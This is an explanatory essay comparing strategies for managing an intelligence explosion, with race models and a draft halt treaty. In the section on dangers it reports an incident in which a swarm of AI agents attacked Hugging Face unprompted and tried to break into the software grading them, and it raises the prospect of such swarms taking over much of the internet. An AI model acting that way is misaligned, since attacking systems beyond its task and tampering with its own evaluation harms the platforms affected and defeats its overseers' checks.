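# Strategies for managing rapid AI development other than dominance

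## The five strategies and the problem they answer

An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat people at all intellectual work could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. AI researchers now call this loop recursive self-improvement. If it starts, governments and companies will need a strategy for getting through the years that follow.

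The strategy with the most prominent backers is dominance, in which one country or company gains a decisive lead in AI and uses it to set the terms for everyone else. There are four main alternatives. Relinquishment means not developing AI beyond some level, for a time or for good. Immunization means letting AI spread while building defenses that limit the harm it can do. Standardization means that rival developers keep working separately but follow common rules that outsiders can check. Co-production means that several countries own, build and govern advanced AI in one joint project.

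### How an intelligence explosion would work

AI progress already compounds. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly trends: a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third. The product is about 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly gain in "effective compute". Growth at a constant rate like this is exponential. Recursive self-improvement could make the rate rise as AI improves, and growth would then be hyperbolic. If the growth rate doubled each time capability doubled, and the first doubling took twelve months, the next would take six months and the one after that three, so the whole infinite series would fit into two years. No physical process grows like this for long. Genewein and colleagues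 expect frictions to slow growth into an S-curve well before that point, but nobody knows where the slowdown will begin.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated the speed of the loop in *Situational Awareness*' chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024). A leading laboratory employed a few hundred top researchers, and he expected the chips available by 2027 to be able to run the equivalent of 100 million. He thought a million times more labor would speed up research only about tenfold, because the automated researchers would share a limited stock of chips for their experiments. That would be enough to make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. Because this speedup needs no new chip factories, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* singles out the software-only version as one that could move faster than society can adapt.

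Part of this is now observable. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported on research at the AI company Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates from OpenAI's data that its models' error in predicting unseen text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

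The speed-up may not become an explosion, which Davidson (2026) calls "far from inevitable" in *Updates from METR report*. Davidson describes a loop in which better AI supplies more research labor, which raises total research effort, which in turn produces better AI. Progress doubled without compute (computing power for training and running AI) running out, so Davidson rejects the view that scarce compute would stop the gains at the start, though it could still do so later.

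### Why it calls for a plan

Legislatures, armies and safety researchers would have to adapt to a decade of change in a year or so. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists ten kinds of challenge that could arrive together. Arguments about strategy mostly concern four dangers.

People might lose control of AI. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to, and tried to break into the software that was grading them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet. People might also misuse AI that works as intended. North Korea's biological weapons program may be limited mainly by the skill of a small circle of scientists, and AI could remove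 that limit.

War is a danger because a country that believes it is permanently falling behind has a reason to attack while it still can. Very few people might also end up with most of the power. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who could refuse orders, but machines could replace them. Companies could hold that power too. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei ranking AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments.

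Measures that reduce one danger can increase another. Letting only a few groups control the best models makes misuse harder, but it also makes it easier for those groups to gain too much power. Hurrying to stay ahead of a dictatorship leaves less time to make the AI controllable. A policy can therefore be sensible under one strategy and harmful under another, which is the main reason to compare whole strategies.

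### Parikh's typology

The five labels come from Parikh, in *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*. Caleb Parikh wrote the essay after March 2025, when a deterrence proposal that it cites came out, and before the end of May 2026. It sets three criteria for a good outcome:

- Developers build powerful AI safely and securely, so that it is neither catastrophically misaligned (pursuing aims its makers did not intend) nor a tool for users to cause catastrophes.
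- Geopolitical instability stays low throughout, with no nuclear war and no state close to seizing power.
- People consider extremely high-stakes, irreversible decisions carefully, and humanity goes on to flourish.

Parikh admits not having thought hard about the list. But the last criterion matters a good deal, because a stable worldwide dictatorship with well-behaved AI could satisfy the other two.

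Each strategy has a short vignette in which it succeeds. Under dominance, the United States automates AI research first, spends its lead on safety, shares some capabilities with allies and holds off everyone else with trade, sanctions and military threats. Under relinquishment, a series of near misses persuades governments and developers to accept a verified moratorium, which they lift in stages after several years of safety research. Under immunization, governments and companies harden infrastructure and build early warning for pandemics, so that attacks happen but stay contained. Under standardization, an independent body inspects data centers and monitors training runs, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, and the major powers jointly punish a country that cheats. Under co-production, which is modeled on the European physics laboratory CERN and the satellite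 consortium Intelsat, several economic powers pool their resources, and no member can rush a system into use without the others.

The vignettes are illustrations, and each assumes that its plan works. Below each one, Parikh lists the conditions under which the plan could succeed, and these lists are the more useful part of the essay.

### The case for dominance

In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the argument for dominance from its proponents' writings. In this account, one developer automates AI research first. Its AI then improves faster than anyone else's, so even a small lead widens. The developer, or its government, uses that AI to build up weapons and industry until it has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it is strong enough to dominate the rest of the world militarily and economically on its own. It can then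 force every other AI program to stop, or offer terms that nobody can refuse.

The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is the best-known version of the argument for dominance. To show that a technological lead can decide a war, Aschenbrenner cites the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with a 20- to 30-year lead destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He argues that if AI compresses decades of weapons research into a few years, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could be just as decisive, even against nuclear arsenals.

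There is also a safety argument for dominance, which is probably the better one. A country with a two-year lead could stop for six months during an intelligence explosion to check its systems without falling behind, which a two-month lead would not allow. Aschenbrenner rejects a treaty between equals because either side could gain everything by secretly breaking it. He prefers winning first and then offering China noninterference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting nonproliferation.

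Amodei (2024) made a similar argument in *Machines of Loving Grace*, hoping that democracies could turn AI superiority into a lasting advantage, an "eternal 1991". In an interview with ChinaTalk, he said that if the United States and China stayed neck and neck, nothing would stop either from pushing on. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) sets a target of a 12-to-24-month lead, up from "at least several months", and relies on chips to reach it. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Its doctrine is milder than Aschenbrenner's because it aims for a standing advantage and denies that the race has a finish line. By September 2026, Amodei wanted to slow frontier AI development while keeping the American lead, and Leavy (2026) objected even to that in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

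Parikh thinks dominance could work if the lead is large, if AI is easy to control, or if progress is so fast that a small lead quickly becomes a large one. The leader must also keep its secrets from leaking to reckless rivals and eventually share the benefits. The plan appeals most to people who are confident that the leading power is much more benevolent than the others, or whose greatest fear is a world where many people hold powerful AI.

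### The case against it

It is unclear how a lead in AI models becomes power over other countries. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities count, by what margin and for how long, and why the argument leaves out energy, manufacturing and logistics. This is a fair criticism of the Gulf War comparison, because the coalition had already built and fielded its better weapons, whereas a country with better AI would still have to design, test and manufacture them. The recent evidence of acceleration is relevant to the early step, in which AI speeds up AI research, but provides little information about the military step.

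The size of the American lead is also in doubt. Aschenbrenner warned that poor security made it trivial for China to steal the key algorithms. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times China's compute, which is harder to steal. If Parrack is right, the United States does have a substantial lead, but the claim that it cannot spare a month looks weaker.

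The more convincing the promise of a decisive advantage, the more reason a rival has to sabotage or attack the leader before the leader gains it. Aschenbrenner concedes that the incentives for first strikes would be "tremendous". The proposed deal with China would come only once American victory is clear, so it would not reduce the danger before then.

Even if the leader wins the race, it must still control the AI it has built. Amadori and colleagues point out that people who expect dominance and people who expect human extinction largely agree about how fast AI will advance, but disagree about whether its operators will stay in control. A lead helps with control only if the leader uses the extra time to work on safety. AI 2040's *Plan A* predicts that racing would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

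The remaining objection is about how the winner would behave at home. Amadori and colleagues doubt that a victorious state would necessarily stay stable, and Amodei has seen the problem too. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports his demand that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. A strategy of dominance has no way to enforce that limit. Once nobody outside can resist the leading state, only its own institutions can check it, and the same AI could weaken them.

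### Telling the alternatives apart

The strategies differ in whether development of frontier AI (the most capable systems at a given time) continues, and in who does it and under whose rules.

| Strategy | Does frontier development continue? | Who does it, under whose rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Yes | One country or company, which sets the rules for everyone |
| Relinquishment | No, for a time or for good | Nobody goes beyond the agreed level |
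| Immunization | Yes | Many developers, with few common limits on what they build |
| Standardization | Yes | Several separate developers, under common rules that outsiders can check |
| Co-production | Yes | One joint project, under rules its member countries set together |

Some of the strategies are similar. A moratorium and standardization both need inspectors, but under a moratorium they look for anyone training a system above the limit, while under standardization they check how developers train such systems. Amodei's proposal of pacing, which slows progress without stopping it, falls between the two. Immunization differs from leaving the market alone because someone has to pay for the defenses and build them in time.

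Two of the labels have other meanings. "Standards" often means technical specifications for products, which industry bodies write and companies adopt. *Private Standards-Based AI Governance* (Mueller, 2025) is about these private standards. They could supply some of the rules for a standardization regime, but the strategy also needs rival powers to accept the rules and submit to checks. In the sociology of science, "co-production" is the thesis that scientific knowledge and social order shape each other. Here it means joint ownership and control of an AI project.

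A joint project open only to one superpower's allies is harder to classify. Parikh calls this "coproduction within a dominant coalition" in a footnote. The classification depends partly on who makes the rules. The project would be co-production among its members if countries such as Japan or the Netherlands could inspect the work and block the release of a system. If Washington kept the models and the final say, the allies would be suppliers and customers of a dominant power. The favorable scenario in Anthropic's paper is of the second kind, because companies in allied countries help make the chips but every frontier laboratory is American.

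Even if the allies had voting rights, China would still see a hostile bloc approaching a decisive advantage, and would have much the same reasons to sabotage it as if the United States were acting alone. In Parikh's vignette, co-production calms fears because each member can watch the project from inside, but non-members don't get that reassurance. An allies-only project with real vetoes is therefore best classed as co-production among its members and dominance toward non-members. It would spread power more widely than a national project, but keep most of the risk of war.

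## The conditions that decide which strategy can work

Whether a strategy can work depends on facts about the technology and who has it. Seven variables cover most of these facts. The table, which largely follows Parikh, shows which strategies each variable helps or hurts. It leaves out effects that are weak or could go either way.

| Condition | Helps | Hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines: AI will soon do essentially all economically and scientifically important work | Dominance | Immunization, standardization, co-production |
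| Fast takeoff: AI goes quickly from partly automating that work to far exceeding people | Dominance | Immunization, standardization, and relinquishment if governments have no time to act |
| Large lead: the front-runner is many months ahead of the next developer or country | Dominance, and relinquishment if the leader wants to stop | Standardization and co-production, if the leader refuses to join |
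| Fast diffusion: capabilities spread quickly through publication, open release, copying or theft | Immunization, standardization | Dominance, relinquishment |
| Hard alignment: developers struggle to build powerful AI that reliably does what they intend | Relinquishment | Dominance, immunization |
| Offense has the advantage: a typical AI advance helps attackers more than defenders | Dominance, relinquishment | Immunization |
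| Poor security: protecting AI systems and research secrets from theft and sabotage is difficult or expensive | Immunization, which needs little secrecy | Dominance, standardization, co-production |

### Timelines and takeoff speed

Timelines determine how long governments have to negotiate treaties and build defenses, while takeoff speed determines how long they have to correct a mistake once AI is doing much of the work. Two strategies need a moderate takeoff speed. For co-production, Parikh wants progress fast enough to keep the joint project ahead of its competitors, but slow enough that no single member could use the models to seize control. For relinquishment, people need time to react to the danger, but they may get used to it if change is too gradual.

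Some forecast timelines are now very short. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the recent acceleration compounds, but calls this extrapolation naive. Mowshowitz cites a similar extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which AI leads research at Anthropic by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Both depend on recent trends continuing, and the evidence of acceleration is open to dispute.

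Part of that evidence is an estimate by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham that prediction error at OpenAI began falling seven times faster in February 2026. The company measures this error, called pretraining loss, after the first stage of training. They based the estimate on 13 models' results on a sample of OpenAI's own code.

This may be two years of ordinary human research paying off all at once rather than the start of an explosion. A commenter on the forum LessWrong points out in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The measure is also incomplete. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely after pretraining, and that the company admits its test sample is small. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*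 that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

The other part is METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that is still active. OpenAI's progress on a broad index of capabilities about doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If each company sped up once for the same reason, Anthropic's doubling could be a one-time gain from better training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also attributes the acceleration on three of its four measures to reasoning models.

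This objection is serious because a single doubling gives faster but steady progress, whereas an intelligence explosion needs the rate to keep rising. METR had other evidence, but outsiders cannot judge it because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

AI's weak judgment could also slow a takeoff. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They improve fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but a computer often can't check whether a research direction is a good choice. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues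 warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

The disagreement is a problem for any strategy that depends on an agreed signal to begin. Anthropic's policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, with AI plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. If a treaty took effect at such a threshold, its parties could disagree about whether it was already in force.

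### Lead and diffusion

A lead is the time the second-placed developer or country would need to reach the leader's present level. If AI starts advancing twice as fast, a six-month lead represents as large a gap in capability as a one-year lead did before. A dominant power could therefore increase its advantage without lengthening its lead.

The best models that anyone can download are Chinese, and they trail the strongest American models by some months. This comparison covers only public models, and Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies also have stronger internal ones. The real American lead may be longer, unless Chinese companies are holding back just as much.

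The few months' delay also measures diffusion, since it is roughly how long passes before a model with comparable capabilities is free to download. Such a short delay is a problem for a plan that requires years of monopoly, although people who download a model still need data centers to run millions of copies. Fast diffusion also makes relinquishment harder, because more groups could break a moratorium, but it helps immunization by giving defenders everywhere the same tools.

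Parikh says standardization needs two conditions that are hard to meet together. Security should be fairly easy, so that inspections don't leak secrets. Diffusion should also be fast enough that rivals will inevitably get powerful AI, perhaps by stealing it, because a leader who expects to keep a monopoly has little reason to accept common rules. Both conditions could hold if rivals catch up mainly through their own research, but if they catch up through theft, inspections become harder to accept.

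Slowing diffusion also has a drawback. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a sensible reason, but the redactions also prevent governments and rivals from checking how close an intelligence explosion is.

### Alignment difficulty, offense and security

If alignment is hard, a dominant country may win the race and then lose control of its own AI. Immunization is also less likely to work, because it needs AI that people can trust with defense. Relinquishment becomes more attractive, but only if, Parikh adds, safety research can advance without more capable AI. If researchers need stronger models to learn how to control them, a halt would give them time they could not use well.

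The latest outside evidence on alignment mostly shows that current AI is still limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They put less weight on safeguards or alignment training. Their review was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. METR also judged catastrophic risk from the July models to be low in a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The protection from limited capabilities is temporary and will end sooner if takeoff is fast.

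The offense-defense balance matters most to immunization, which fails if attacks improve faster than defenses. The balance can differ between kinds of attack, so a country might have good protection against hackers and very little against an engineered virus. If attackers have the advantage, that favors dominance or relinquishment, because both limit who has the strongest AI.

Every strategy that keeps something secret takes work to secure. Standardization lets inspectors near valuable models, and co-production gives many governments access to the same project, so Parikh makes reasonably easy security a condition of both. Dominance also needs security, because a stolen model can quickly erase the leader's advantage.

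### Whether the conditions go together

There are plausible arguments that several of these variables are correlated. If they are, some combinations of conditions are unlikely, and a strategy that suits only those combinations deserves less attention.

Short timelines may favor offense. A single attacker can use a new technology as soon as it works, while a defense often has to spread through a whole society by legal and voluntary means. Every hospital has to update its computers, for example, but a criminal needs to find only one that has not. The argument works for such defenses but is weaker where a few companies can protect everyone, as when the maker of a widely used browser sends out a security update. It also assumes that attackers get the technology early. If developers give defenders access months before anyone else, short timelines need not favor offense.

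If alignment is hard, that may also favor offense, because reliable defensive AI would be difficult to build and AI itself would be another threat. Attackers need AI that follows instructions too, but they are probably less affected, since they can try many times and a defender can withstand only a few failures. Still, AI that nobody would trust to run a power grid might be safe enough to search software for flaws under human supervision.

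The argument that longer timelines mean a slower takeoff is less convincing. A later arrival could mean a more gradual climb from today's capabilities, but progress could also stall for ten years for lack of one idea and then jump when someone finds it. The jump could be especially large if chips had kept improving in the meantime. A strategy that relies on a gentle takeoff should therefore prepare separately for a fast one, even if timelines are long.

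### Why developers race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of why developers hurry when they know that hurrying is dangerous, which none of the variables above explains. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

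A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large *µ* means skill matters much more than corner-cutting.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, and all choose the same *s*. Each team then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Cutting safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises that chance by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. The cost is an extra risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to *ε*/*n*. At the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its choice alone, the gain equals the cost:

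*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

If *µ* is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster when *µ* = 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
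| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity make disaster more likely here. A joint project could reduce both, by merging teams and by making each country care less about who finishes first. However, extra teams can lower the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and the best team in a large group is unlikely to be weak.

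More surprisingly, teams have less reason to take risks when they don't know how they compare with their rivals. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close. Standardization could therefore encourage risk-taking if inspections reveal exactly who is ahead. Inspectors could reduce this problem by reporting whether each developer follows the rules without publishing a ranking. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) accepted that OpenAI's loss data would give competitors a clearer picture of its position, judging common safety measures to be more urgent.

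Sharing research could have a different effect from revealing a ranking. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. In the model, if every laboratory publishes its findings immediately, none can get ahead, and all slow to the pace they would choose together. Gan treats this as an ideal case because real publication is late and incomplete. The case also assumes that every competitor publishes, but a foreign rival could read the findings and keep its own work secret.

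In Gan's main example, the takeoff lasts 18 months when three laboratories race and 69 months when all three follow the same limit on research. Most of the difference comes from the contest for the prize. If only one laboratory holds back, the benefit is much smaller, because its rivals slow down only partly. The figures are illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that the laboratories race at that speed. The model can therefore show how competition might produce a race this fast, but it is weak evidence that competition does.

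### A two-player example

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is never worse than a rival's victory at full enmity. A simpler example can give the two outcomes different payoffs. Suppose that countries A and B each choose to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 6. If one country races alone and wins, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 5 on average. Any race also has a probability *p* of catastrophe, which is worth −20 to both.

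Racing alone is then worth 10 × (1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 10 − 30*p*. The same calculation gives A's other payoffs:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---:|---:|
| A holds back | 6 | −20*p* |
| A races | 10 − 30*p* | 5 − 25*p* |

If B holds back, A gains by racing only when 10 − 30*p* is more than 6, which means *p* is below about 0.13. If B races, A does better by also racing at any *p* below 1, because holding back does not prevent the catastrophe and gives up A's chance of winning.

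At a 5% risk, a country that races gets 8.5 if its rival holds back and 3.75 if its rival races, while a country that holds back gets 6 and −1 in the same two cases. Both countries therefore race and get 3.75 each, although both could have had 6, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. At a 20% risk, a country that races while its rival holds back gets only 4, so each prefers to hold back if the other does. But if either expects the other to race, it will race too, and both will get 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis analyzed security competition between states as both kinds of game.

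The amount of trust needed in the stag hunt depends on the danger. A should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will too is above 5(1 − *p*) / (1 + 25*p*). That is 89% when the risk of catastrophe is 15%, 67% when it is 20%, and 41% when it is 30%. More evidence of danger therefore helps even after both countries put the risk above the 13% threshold, because each needs less confidence that the other will hold back.

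Convincing only one country of the risk is not enough to prevent a race. Suppose A believes the risk is 30% and B believes it is 5%. B will race whatever A does. A expects this, and by its own estimate it gets −2.5 if it also races and −6 if it holds back. So A races, even though it is right to worry. Even if both privately believe the risk is 30%, each may still race if it doubts that the other believes it. Joint research on the risk, or an incident that everyone can examine, would be more useful than a warning that only one government trusts.

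The 13% threshold also depends on the chosen payoffs. If winning alone were worth 20 instead of 10, racing against a restrained rival would be the better choice up to a 35% risk. Talk of a decisive advantage can therefore make a race more likely even when nobody changes their estimate of the danger. And if being beaten were as bad as catastrophe, the trust needed at a 20% risk would rise from 67% to 86%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seems unacceptable.

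The least realistic assumption may be that one racing country is as dangerous as two. Suppose one racing country creates a 20% risk and two create a 40% risk. If its rival races, A now gets −5 from racing and −4 from holding back, so it should hold back even without an agreement. Whether holding back alone makes sense therefore depends on how much danger each additional racer adds.

In the stag hunt, verification provides reassurance, since both countries already want to hold back if the other does. In the prisoner's dilemma, each wants to cheat even if it trusts the other to hold back, so verification has to make cheating worse than complying. At a 5% risk of catastrophe, inspectors would need to catch about 53% of cheating early enough for the rival to join the race on equal terms. Catching 80% that early would deter cheating even if both countries believed there was no risk.

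Those standards are possible to meet, but meeting them "in time" is hard. A country that discovers cheating after three months may still catch up in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one it may already have lost. Dasdan discusses how repeated play can sustain cooperation when players are patient and can detect and punish cheating. But an AI race might not be repeated, because a winner with a decisive advantage could escape punishment. Any penalty would have to take effect before anyone gained that advantage.

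## Relinquishment: halting frontier AI development

In the two-player example, both countries do better if both hold back than if both race. Relinquishment is the strategy of getting everyone to hold back. The proposal and most of the objections to it predate modern AI.

### From Joy's essay to calls for a ban

Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, argued for what he called relinquishment in a Wired essay (2000). He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products could reproduce, so a single accident or attack might spread without limit. He rejected defensive "shields" because he thought nobody could build them in time and their side effects could be as dangerous as the original threat. He concluded that the remaining option was to give up the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

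The philosopher Max More called Joy's proposal unrealistic within weeks, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, gave a more useful reply in his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that all bioengineered treatments were cancelled because somebody might misuse the same methods. He thought broad relinquishment would require a totalitarian state and would drive the work underground to less responsible people. But he accepted narrow relinquishment, such as engineers agreeing not to build machines that reproduce in the natural environment while continuing the rest of nanotechnology.

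One of Joy's own forecasts supports Kurzweil's caution. Joy thought a breakthrough in molecular assemblers, machines that build things atom by atom, was quite likely within 20 years, but it had not come by 2020. A broad ban on nanotechnology would have given up a lot of useful chemistry and electronics to avert a danger that was not close. Joy's guess that intelligent robots might be possible by 2030 now looks much more accurate.

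The first widely publicized call for a halt came in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No major laboratory paused, and Musk launched his own AI company that summer.

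Later proposals went further. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) set out a draft worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes the Vermont senator as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. By then some AI companies were also proposing to slow development but not stop it.

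Most of these proposals are narrow in Kurzweil's sense, because they target only the most capable general-purpose models. But those models are the AI industry's main product, so even a narrow ban would be expensive.

### Pauses, moratoriums, bans and the Off Switch

The proposals differ in what would end the halt. A short pause, like the one in the 2023 letter, ends on a set date regardless of progress. A moratorium lasts until some condition is met. For example, *S. 4214* (2026), which Sanders proposed in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress enacts a law to protect the public from AI. A permanent ban has no exit condition, although a later government could repeal it.

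The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, distinguishes between being able to stop AI development and deciding to do so. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by its researchers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, uses "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure needed to restrict dangerous AI internationally, and "Halt" for governments' use of it.

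Building the ability to halt AI development doesn't commit anyone to using it. A government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% and one that puts it at 30% could both want to know where the world's AI chips are. Without that knowledge, a government that decided to stop could not tell whether its rivals had stopped too. The drawback is that the ability to shut down other people's AI gives power to whoever holds it.

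### A draft agreement in detail

MIRI has also drafted a treaty to show what a Halt could look like. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text, with a commentary on each article. Scher and colleagues present the treaty's numbers as best guesses.

The United States and China lead a coalition that aims for worldwide membership. At first they are the only members of its Executive Council, which acts by consensus, so each has a veto. A technical body handles the daily work. Other countries have a reason to join because only members may buy AI chips and the machines that make them. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept the rules without formally joining, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

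**What they stop.** The treaty limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance approval, monitoring and a list of permitted techniques |
| Any run below 10²² FLOP | No restriction |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |

The upper limit is so low that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025. One of them, V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. New models would therefore have to be trained with less compute than many that people already use, although existing models could keep running. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. The treaty also presumes that anyone who breaks the limits without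 permission is trying to build superintelligence, which avoids arguments about whether a particular model qualifies.

Members have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it into a declared facility. This threshold follows from the training limits. A hobbyist with an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, in about a week, but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban begins.

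The treaty restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips and ways to spread training across hidden sites. Scher and colleagues dislike these restrictions but think they are unavoidable. Without them, better algorithms would gradually make the limits on training ineffective. If algorithms keep cutting the computation needed by two-thirds each year, then after a little over four years a run at 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, would produce a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today.

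The agreement would last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. The suggested conditions for lifting it include a research field with years of success at solving alignment problems, a consensus that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. The last condition resembles co-production, so this version of relinquishment would eventually become a different strategy.

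Part of the draft treaty's design is already becoming outdated. Scher and colleagues wanted to halt development before AI could automate much of AI research. They warned that a later halt would have to control inference (running finished models) as well as training, and that monitoring inference might become impossible. If METR is right that AI caused most of the recent doubling in speed at Anthropic, that level of automation has arrived or is close. A treaty signed now would have to limit what laboratories may use their existing models for, and the draft has few provisions for that.

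### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a national version in September 2026. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), their bill would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence issued safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

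The bill therefore combines a permanent ban with a moratorium. The moratorium's exit condition is much easier to meet than MIRI's, because a department can issue rules whether or not anyone has solved alignment. A quick and lenient department could end the pause within a year or so.

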